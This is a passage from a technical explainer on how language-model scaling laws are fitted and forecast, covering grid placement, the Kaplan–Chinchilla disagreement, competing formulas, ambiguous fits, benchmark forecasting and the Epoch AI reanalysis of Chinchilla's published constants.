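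The size of the shift doesn't depend on the budget, so every dot moves by the same factor. On log axes, the whole line moves up or down without tilting, so its slope (the exponent) is still correct but its intercept, which sets its height, is wrong. Czech and colleagues found an intercept error of 0.3% for a grid of model sizes from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% for a grid from one sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Because the intercept is a logarithm, the 4.1% error means the recommendation is 5.1% too few tokens. On a much more lopsided surface, with one exponent three times the other, the same wide grid leads to a recommendation of 23% too few.

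An error of 5% is small compared with the other uncertainties in a scaling law, but poor placement of the grid can do more harm. Researchers don't know the optimum in advance, so they have to guess where to centre each set of runs. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the line again shifts without tilting. If the guess gets worse as the budget grows, the slope changes too, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further. No grid width is safe in all cases, because bad centring affects narrow grids most and the lopsided curve affects wide ones most. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

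To estimate the possible cost for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, they recovered the points from Meta's published figure and applied Approach 2, which reproduced Meta's own exponent for tokens, 0.537. They then extended the line to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train its largest model. Compared with a single formula fitted to the same points, Approach 2 overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%, and therefore gave too small a model. A better split between model size and data would have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, a saving they estimated at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The waste is small relative to the error in the number of tokens because loss changes little near the optimal model size.

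This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the noise-free Chinchilla test and has a different cause. Llama 3's exponents are nearly equal, so its curves are almost symmetric. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with a narrow grid that drifted to three times the optimum, the waste was only 0.2%. They attribute most of the rest to how the real runs were spread around the optimum. But the baseline they compare against is also an extrapolated fit, and nobody trained both versions of the model at full scale to see which was better.

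Their quality filters support this diagnosis, and two account for nearly all the improvement. One removes points that stick out too far on one side of a valley. The other discards all the points for a budget if they don't clearly form a valley, because the parabola opens downwards or its curvature is too uncertain. After filtering, Approach 2 and the single formula gave nearly the same answer for Llama 3, and the waste almost vanished. On the Chinchilla data, the waste fell from 37.9% to 12.5%. Filtering corrects for bad sampling but can't make a lopsided curve symmetric, so the smaller error remains whenever the grid is wide.

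A reader can do a rough version of this check by eye. In a trustworthy IsoFLOP plot, every curve has a visible minimum with a similar spread of points on each side. If the points at the highest budgets lie mostly on one side of the minimum, the extrapolated line is less trustworthy, even if it fits the estimated minima closely.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The choices described so far explain much of the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute with an exponent of 0.88 in their unadjusted data, which implies a model 7.6 times as large for ten times the compute. Their exponent fell to 0.73 after they corrected for batches that were too large. Chinchilla's was about 0.50.

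Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the higher exponent and then remove its causes one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Growth in best size for 10× compute (RefinedWeb) |
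|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 6.8× |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 5.1× |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 4.0× |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 3.7× |
| Tune the optimizer, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 3.1× |

Counting the last layer lowers the exponent. Leaving it out makes a model's size and training compute look smaller by the same factor, so its dot moves down and to the left along a line with a slope of 1. Small models' dots move furthest, which pulls the fitted slope towards 1.

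The warmup problem also affected small models most. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.57 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should train on only about 100 million tokens in total, far fewer than the warmup alone. To get past the warmup, small models had to train on far more text than they needed. This made the best models at low budgets look too small, and the line from low to high budgets look too steep. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters in the model.

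The last correction was to the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. Kaplan's batches were so large that the optimizer adjusted a small model's parameters only a few hundred times per run. Porian and colleagues used batches about 30 times smaller for their smallest model than for their largest, and changed the learning rate and one other setting to match. The exponent on RefinedWeb was then within 0.6% of 0.50. When extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the line predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

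Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to learning-rate decay, but matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03. Decay lowers the loss but hardly changes which model size is best. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, offers a related explanation, that Kaplan used early checkpoints from runs that had not converged. In the last row of the table, however, Porian and colleagues also took many points from partway through their runs and still obtained Chinchilla's exponent.

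The order of the corrections affects how much of the gap each one seems to explain. With the tuned optimizer but Kaplan's counting and warmup, the exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73. The tuning may also have favoured Chinchilla's answer, because it used runs with exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues estimated that ideal tuning for every run would change the exponent by less than 0.032, far too little to restore the old result.

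All five RefinedWeb lines fit their dots very closely. R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when the dots lie exactly on the line, was 0.999 for the reproduction of Kaplan's setup and 0.997 for the fully corrected version. A tight fit shows that the dots follow a regular pattern, but that pattern can include error. Most of the error here came from how the researchers had trained the models and counted their size, and it was as regular as the trend, so the dots still lay close to a line.

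### What papers leave out

Readers can allow for these choices only if the authors report them. Li and colleagues found that, of 51 papers, 40 describe how the models were trained, 36 define the variables in the formula, and 29 describe the evaluation. Only 28 describe how the curve was fitted, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 released scores or checkpoints. Fifteen papers don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, so a reader can't tell whether the count includes the last layer. That choice changed Porian and colleagues' exponent by 0.13 on RefinedWeb.

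When Li and colleagues tried to fit the formula from Kaplan's paper, the best amount of training data came out as a single token with every setting they tried. They suspect this is partly because the paper leaves out so much of its procedure.

DeepMind never released the raw losses behind the Chinchilla study's IsoFLOP curves, so later researchers work from 245 points transcribed from a figure, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) used such a reconstruction to show that the published fit from the study's third method doesn't match the data. Porian and colleagues released their data, code and model checkpoints, so Li and colleagues could test other fitting choices on the same runs.

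## How the choice of formula changes a scaling-law curve and its forecast

After plotting a study's training runs as points, researchers choose a formula for the curve and use software to fit its constants. Several formulas usually give nearly the same curve within the range of the measured runs. Outside that range the curves diverge, and the forecast depends heavily on the chosen formula and the fitted constants.

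### The main formulas and their assumptions

| Formula | Constants to fit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law: L = a / N^b | 2 | Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same percentage, without limit |
| Power law with a floor: L = E + A / N^α | 3 | Each tenfold increase cuts the gap between the loss and the floor E by the same percentage |
| Surface: L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β | 5 | Too few parameters (N) and too little data (D) each add a separate amount to the loss |
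| Broken power law | 6 or more | The slope changes at one or more points along the curve |

Approach 3 in the Chinchilla study uses the surface, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to predict the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. If researchers enlarge the model but keep the dataset fixed, the A term shrinks and the B term stays the same, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. A floor estimated from a plot of loss against model size can therefore be partly due to limited data.

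In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a separate floor and exponent for each dataset size, and argue that these one-variable fits describe the runs better than the surface does. They also fitted an exponential curve with a floor to the same points, to check whether a power law was the right shape. With one exception, the power law's mean squared error was at least 5 times smaller than the exponential's, and in some cases 100 times smaller.

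The surface also rules out any interaction between model size and data, so doubling the data must lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this by adding one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, the formula gives the Chinchilla surface. The analysis showed that extra data helps larger models more. The surface fitted well in the middle of the grid of runs but missed by several percent at the corners, where a model had far too much or too little data for its size.

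On a grid of 134 runs, the fitted Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 0.81% within the fitted range. On three much larger runs, its average error was 5.17%, compared with 0.70% for a formula with an extra exponent. On a second grid, of 404 runs, their errors at the largest scale were close, at 2.46% and 2.31% respectively. But at the compute budgets of today's largest models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ about 100-fold.

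In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues allowed the slope itself to change. With one break, their formula is:

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the model size, the amount of data or the compute. The gap above the floor falls with exponent c₀ when x is well below d, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ when x is well above d. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative enough, the curve turns upwards, so the formula can describe performance that gets worse with scale. With further breaks, each of which adds three constants, it can also describe performance that gets worse before it improves. This flexibility helps the formula fit data that already contain a break, but a break beyond the measured points can't be detected from those points.

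A power law can't hold at the smallest scales either. As D approaches zero, B/D^β grows without limit, but a model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.8. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as holding in a middle range, between the plateau where the model can only guess and the floor.

### A forecast that falls through the floor

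Suppose data is unlimited and the true loss is L = 1.8 + 482/N^0.348. A researcher who doesn't know the formula trains one model with 10⁸ parameters and another with 10⁹, and measures losses of 2.59 and 2.16. The table compares the true curve with three others that pass through the same two points.

| Parameters | True loss (floor 1.8) | No floor | Floor 1.5 | Floor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 3.57 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 4.26 |
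| 10⁸ (measured) | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 10⁹ (measured) | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 2.04 |
| 10¹² | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Exponent | 0.348 | 0.080 | 0.222 | 0.581 |

The pure power law is slightly below the true floor at 10¹⁰ parameters, and at 10¹² it predicts a loss of 1.24, which no model could reach. Its exponent is less than a quarter of the true one, because a curve heading for zero has to fall slowly to match points that are levelling off. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its correct value.

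More runs between the two sizes would help only a little. Halfway along the log axis, at about 316 million parameters, the true loss is 2.33 and the pure power law gives 2.36. If the researcher fitted a straight line on log axes to many runs in this range, the plot would look like a clean power law, because most residuals would be 0.02 or less, about the difference that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to chance.

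A single run at 10⁷ parameters would easily distinguish between the four curves, which range from 3.12 to 4.26 at that size. Small runs take little compute, so adding smaller models is a good way to estimate the floor, as long as they follow the same trend as the large ones.

### How software chooses the constants

To fit the surface, an algorithm needs one number that measures how poorly a set of constants fits the points. Approach 3 calculates this number in three steps.

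1. For each run, subtract the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted loss. The difference z is close to the percentage error. A prediction of 2.42 for a measured loss of 2.40 gives 0.0083, or about 0.8%.
2. Convert each difference into a penalty with the Huber loss, which is z²/2 if z is no larger than δ in either direction, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001.
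3. Average the penalties over all the runs. This average is the fitting error, and the best constants are the ones that make it smallest.

If the penalty were the square of the error, a 10% error would count 100 times as much as a 1% error. With the Huber loss it counts about 10 times as much, so a few failed runs can't pull the curve towards them.

The algorithm, called L-BFGS, starts from a guess and keeps adjusting the constants to reduce the fitting error until no small change helps. With this formula, it can stop even when a different set of constants would fit better. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started it from every combination of 5 values for the floor, 6 each for A and B, and 5 for each of the two exponents. They kept the best result from these 5 × 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 starting points.

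This procedure doesn't show how close the best result is to the true minimum. It can also go wrong for simple reasons. In the Chinchilla paper, the optimizer stopped too early, which made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow. The search also returns only one set of constants, even if a quite different set fits almost as well. A higher floor with a steeper exponent can fit the data about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one, as the table above shows in an extreme case. Real studies have more than two points, but often not many. Among the papers for which Li and colleagues had a count, the number of points ranged from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

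### Plotting the loss minus the floor

An excess-loss plot shows the gap L − E between the loss and its fitted floor on log axes. The line looks straight partly because the fitting algorithm sets E to bring the gaps as close as possible to a power law, so its straightness is weaker evidence for the formula than it may appear.

The example's true losses at 10⁷, 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters show the effect clearly. A straight line requires each gap to be the same fraction of the one before.

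| Assumed floor | Second gap ÷ first | Third ÷ second | Fourth ÷ third | Shape on log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 | Flattens |
| 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Straight |
| 1.9 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.23 | Steepens |

An error of 0.1 in the floor visibly bends the line. A researcher who tried all three values would naturally publish the middle one because it gives the straightest line. That choice would be correct here, but the researcher could choose the straightest line in the same way even if the data didn't follow the formula.

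Noise matters more near the floor. At 10¹² parameters the gap is only 0.03, so a chance difference of 0.02 between runs would change it by more than half. A run that landed below the estimated floor could not be plotted, because its gap would be negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

Sometimes a fit uses a loss floor estimated by an earlier fit. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) plots models' loss on one dataset against their loss on another. It first fits a scaling law for each dataset to estimate its floor, then subtracts the floors and fits the line relating the two losses. In a few cases where the first fit was impossible, it used the lowest loss any model had reached as the floor. The real floor is probably lower, since a better model could reach a lower loss.

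A reader can ask to see the same points without the floor subtracted, and the range of floors that fit about equally well. The most convincing test is to estimate the floor from the smaller runs and check whether the line stays straight through larger runs left out of the fit.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far forecasts from equally good fits can differ. They used four published sets of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from an Apple study, and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models trained for scaling research. They fitted the five-constant surface to each set with the usual method, starting from 3,125 combinations of constants.

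They then looked for other sets of constants with the same or lower fitting error, which is the measure researchers normally use to choose a fit. From these, they picked the two that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 on the dataset where they were closest, and by a factor of 146 where they were furthest apart.

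Ratios this large are possible because the curves are so flat. In the worked example, going from 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters lowers the loss by only 0.04. Two curves that differ by 0.04 in that region would look almost identical on a plot, but the model sizes they predict for a given loss would differ by a factor of ten.

Part of the disagreement comes from poor searches for the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculated that the standard fits had fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. A better search would lower the error that rival curves have to match, which would exclude some of them. More starting points usually narrowed the range of curves, but on the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125. But the search they used to find the extreme curves could have missed more extreme ones, so the real range for fits that good could be wider.

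They built a synthetic example to show that better searching wouldn't always solve the problem. It had ten points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, generated from a broken power law with an exponent of 0.47 before the break and 0.33 after it, plus 2% random noise. They then fitted L = E + A/C^α, where C is compute, and found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%.

They also proved that both fits were within 1% of the best possible one. Their method divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any fit in each box could have. It discards boxes that can't beat the best fit found so far and splits the rest until little improvement is possible. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

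Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this dataset so that several fits would work, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, all the fits within 1% of the best predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, but the broken power law that generated the points gives about 0.045. The predictions are all too high because the fitted formula has a floor that the true formula lacks. A band of near-best fits shows the uncertainty for only one formula, so a reader still needs to check what other formulas would predict.

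### Forecasts tested on larger runs

Despite these problems, fitted scaling laws have made some very good forecasts. The best known is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. In the report's plot, the dotted line is the curve fitted to the smaller models, and GPT-4's final loss falls almost exactly on it.

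As with Chinchilla, the forecast came before the result, which makes it strong evidence. But outsiders can't repeat the forecast, because the horizontal axis shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training compute or data.

Delphi, from the open research project Marin, is easier to inspect because the project released its models and the data behind its plots. The model card for marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the team registered a forecast in advance for its largest run, which used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

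The Delphi test by Mlodozeniec and Frei used the same suite of models, extended by about the same factor. The two results are compatible. The Marin team's curve was right at that scale, but other curves that fitted the small runs at least as well as the standard fit would have given different forecasts, and the small runs alone weren't enough to tell which forecast was right.

Another successful forecast comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much compute. The average forecast error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

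Other tests fit a formula to some existing runs and use it to predict the rest. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, fitting those with up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms of size and data. A quadratic that flattens out as loss curves do must eventually turn upwards, so it can't be right at extreme scales, but such a formula may still forecast better over a short distance.

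*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested a formula for models trained repeatedly on the same data. When fitted to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, the formula had a typical error of 5% on those models and about 8% on models 2 to 20 times larger.

A small percentage error in loss can be large compared with the improvement being forecast. In the worked example, the loss falls from 1.96 to 1.83 as the model grows a hundredfold, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² parameters. Someone who predicted no improvement would be off by only 7%. By that standard, a forecast within 0.2% is impressive and one within 1% is useful, but a 5% error could equal most of the improvement the forecast was meant to predict.

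### Forecasting benchmark scores

Most readers care more about what a model can do than about its loss. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. The formula was a power law without a floor:

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Averaging its logarithm gives much more weight to problems the model nearly always fails. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. The forecast was therefore of a different quantity from the 67.0% HumanEval score that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.

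OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because a pass rate is difficult or impossible to estimate when small models almost never solve a problem. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and its plot shows only the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI states that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. These results show that some capabilities are predictable, but readers would most want a forecast for the omitted problems, since they include the tasks that small models couldn't yet do.

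OpenAI acknowledged that other capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A line fitted to the earlier models would have forecast a further decline.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such irregularities are. They took 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and checked whether scores improved in a straight line as loss fell, after a mathematical transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed this trend closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

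The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and formatted the questions differently. On the reading test CoQA, the choice of text for measuring loss determined which of two training datasets appeared to give better scores. Some of the irregularity may come from how widely the models' losses varied. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in one study because the models had very similar losses, but they showed a trend in the other, where the losses varied more.

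The 39% figure therefore describes one collection of fairly small models and tasks, and isn't a general success rate for benchmark forecasts. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulties. But their results mean that a smooth loss curve isn't enough to justify a smooth forecast for a particular benchmark, so forecasters have to check that benchmark separately.

One reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability to these probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if the other three options share the rest almost equally, but wrong if one of them has 40%. The correct option has the same probability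 in both cases, so a scaling law for that probability alone can't predict the score.

A common remedy is to forecast in two steps. The Delphi team first uses compute to predict a smooth measure, such as the probability of the correct answer or the number of bits needed to encode each byte of a correct solution. It then converts this measure into a score using an S-shaped curve. According to marin-community, scores stay near random guessing below about 10²¹ FLOP while the smooth measure improves steadily, so the first step can detect progress that doesn't show up in the scores.

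The second step can magnify an error in the first. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 80% as bits per byte fall from 0.60 to 0.50. An error of 0.02 in the predicted bits per byte would then move the forecast by about 12 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found this problem when it retested the method on Delphi's models. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but with enough of the larger models held out, the predictions of bits per byte became inaccurate, and so did the predicted scores. The Delphi team had fitted its S-shaped curve to models from outside the suite, including stronger ones. A company training a model larger than any publicly available one has no outside models at that level to fit the curve to.

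## Recovering the data behind a published figure: the Chinchilla case

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and three other researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the 245 Chinchilla runs from one figure in the DeepMind paper, whose PDF stores the position and colour of every dot. They then refitted the Approach 3 formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to those runs. A reader could repeat the audit described in their paper, *Chinchilla Scaling*, with free software.

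### From dots to numbers

The method works because the figure is a vector graphic, so the file contains instructions for drawing each shape rather than a grid of coloured pixels. The horizontal axis shows training compute and the vertical axis shows model size, both on logarithmic scales. Each dot's colour shows the loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* describes the two axes the other way round in its text. The recovery takes six steps.

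1. Download the PDF and save the figure as SVG, a vector format that stores a drawing as readable text.
2. Find the group of dots in the SVG file and copy each dot's coordinates and fill colour.
3. Use labels or lines with known values to convert coordinates into compute and model size. On this vertical axis, 97.4 drawing units correspond to a tenfold change in size. A dot half that distance below the 10-billion label is therefore a model with 10 billion ÷ √10, or about 3.2 billion parameters.
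4. Read the colours along the figure's colour bar, which covers losses from 2 to 5 on a log scale, and match each dot's colour to a loss.
5. Calculate the number of training tokens, which the figure doesn't show, as D = C/6N.
6. Fit the formula with the original objective and the original grid of starting points.

The colours limit how precisely the losses can be recovered. The colour bar has 256 colours, so neighbouring colours represent losses that differ by about 0.36%, or roughly 0.01. That is half the chance variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs.

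Model size was harder to read because the vertical axis has no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each text label lined up with its value. Overestimating a model's size leads to underestimating its token count, and vice versa.

Five dots near 10¹⁹ FLOP have losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. All five models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Nobody outside DeepMind knows why these runs did so badly, and the formula can't fit them well, so the main refit uses the other 240 points.

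### The published and refitted constants

The table compares the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, the more precise versions that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source file, and the constants from the refit. The last two rows are calculated from these constants.

| | Published, rounded | Published, full precision | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
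| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Best tokens per parameter for a 70-billion-parameter model | 109 | 66 | 18 |

The last row is calculated by setting αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β, which holds at the best split of a compute budget. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate about 70 tokens per parameter for the published fit and 20 for the refit. Only the refit agrees with the ratio used to train Chinchilla and with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods.

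The conflict is visible in the original paper. For a model with 67 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues list 1.5 trillion tokens under Approach 1, 1.7 trillion under Approach 2 and 4.1 trillion under Approach 3. At 10 trillion parameters, the Approach 3 figure is almost five times the Approach 2 figure. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 predicted smaller optimal models and attributed this partly to the Huber loss, which had treated the low-compute runs as outliers. But the refit used the same Huber loss and agreed with the other approaches, so the loss didn't cause the discrepancy.

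### Checking the residuals

The simplest test of a published formula is to calculate its prediction for every recovered run and plot the residuals, which should cluster around zero if the formula fits. The refit's residuals did, but those from the rounded published constants were off-centre. The refit's predictions were closer to the measured loss than those from the published constants for 90% of the runs.

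Most of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Even this small change matters because β is an exponent on a very large number. For a run with 10¹¹ tokens, it makes the data term B/D^β too large by a factor of (10¹¹)^0.0049, or about 1.13. For the billion-parameter model in the table, rounding all the constants raises the predicted loss by 0.05, more than twice the chance variation between Kaplan's runs.

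Besiroglu and colleagues discovered the rounding problem only after releasing the first version of their paper. When they repeated the test with the full-precision constants, the two sets of residuals no longer looked very different. To compare the fits more precisely, they calculated the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the recovered losses are under each set of constants. It was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the full-precision ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore explains about 87% of the gap between the rounded constants and the refit, but the remaining difference of 42 is far too large to be due to chance.

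A residual plot may therefore not show an error that matters for planning. At full precision, the published constants and the refit predict almost the same loss for the billion-parameter model, but they imply very different optimal amounts of data for a model 70 times larger.

### Checking the confidence interval

In Approach 3, the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported a = 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455, which doesn't contain the estimate. The interval is also suspiciously narrow compared with those for Approach 1 (0.488 to 0.502) and Approach 2 (0.462 to 0.534).

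Besiroglu and colleagues ran a bootstrap with 4,000 resamples of the 240 points to see how wide the interval should have been. The standard error of *a* was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one.

Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is 600,000. DeepMind reported just over 400 and probably had fewer than 500.

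Readers can do this check without recovering any data. They need only the number of runs, the reported interval and the interval from a comparable study.

### What went wrong in the original fit

Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed the cause after the audit appeared. The DeepMind team had averaged the fitting penalties over the runs instead of summing them. In principle, this makes no difference, because the same constants minimise the sum and the average.

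Averaging over about 400 runs makes every improvement about 400 times smaller, but the optimizer's stopping threshold stays the same, so the optimizer stopped before it reached the best constants.

The same fault explains the narrow interval. Each bootstrap refit stopped close to its starting point, so the results were nearly identical and their spread didn't measure the uncertainty in the data.

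### The reported error in the extraction

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, repeated the extraction in a post also titled *Chinchilla Scaling*. Jones read the coordinates from the uncompressed PDF without converting it to SVG. The compute values agreed with Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by up to about 10%.

The two extractions set the vertical scale differently. Jones used the top edge of the plot, taken as 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line labelled 40B. On this scale, a tenfold change in model size covers 98.6 drawing units instead of Epoch AI's 97.4. The resulting difference in estimated model size is negligible for the largest models but grows for smaller ones, reaching about 3% at 10 billion parameters and 9% at 100 million.

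When Jones contacted the Epoch AI team, Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, not exactly 40. Jones then checked the figure's other panel, which has model size on its horizontal axis. Placing the line at 39.554 billion made the smallest and largest sizes there match those in the original paper. Epoch AI's scale gives the same value, since the line is 39.24 units below the 100-billion mark and 100 ÷ 10^(39.24/97.42) is 39.55. The apparent error in the replication therefore came almost entirely from reading a rounded label as exact.

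Jones's post still includes a refit with the "corrected" sizes. The refit gives the same E, α and β to two decimal places, and only A changes noticeably, from 514 to 549. The audit would have come out much the same whichever scale was right.

Larger errors in model size don't necessarily matter either. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of the study's 50 models from their listed dimensions. The sizes given by a standard formula differed from the reported sizes for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

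Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but not its trend as compute grew. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model did change the trend, as did stretching the range of sizes. They found that α changes in inverse proportion to the stretch. Jones's disagreement with Epoch AI amounted to a stretch of only 1.2%, which would change α by about 0.004, well below the refit's standard error of 0.02.

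### Which Chinchilla conclusions survived

The refit did not change the main conclusion that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. It gives a = 0.51, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 from Approaches 1 and 2. Hoffmann and colleagues also applied Approach 2 to two other datasets and got 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

DeepMind's direct tests don't depend on the faulty fit. In one, Chinchilla beat Gopher. In a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size Approach 1 recommends, did better than one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation.

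Approach 3 originally gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, the lower end of DeepMind's range of 40 to 70 billion. The refitted formula gives about 72 billion, close to the upper end, which DeepMind chose.

According to the refitted formula, training the smaller, 40-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens would have given a loss only about 0.004 above the best possible for that compute budget. That is equivalent to wasting about 12% of the compute.

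The error matters more for work that used the published constants directly. Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists such work, including studies of the cost of running models and of their carbon footprint, a popular essay about developers running out of training data, and some of Epoch AI's own research. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.142 with the published constants and 0.075 with the refitted ones, so anyone using the published constants would have estimated nearly twice as much remaining improvement from more data.

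The refitted constants also vary with the runs included and the fitting objective. When Besiroglu and colleagues included the five outliers, E rose to 1.89 and β to 0.45. They say their main conclusions still held and list a as 0.512 for this fit, but the α and β they list with it give an a of 0.57. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered runs with several objectives, and β ranged from 0.41 to 0.46 and a from 0.56 to 0.57.

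The recovered data support 20 tokens per parameter near Chinchilla's scale, but extrapolating to much larger models adds uncertainty. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 were consistent with their main refit.

### Recovering data from other figures

How much of the data a reader can recover depends on how the publisher made the figure. If the figure stays sharp when enlarged, it is probably a vector graphic.

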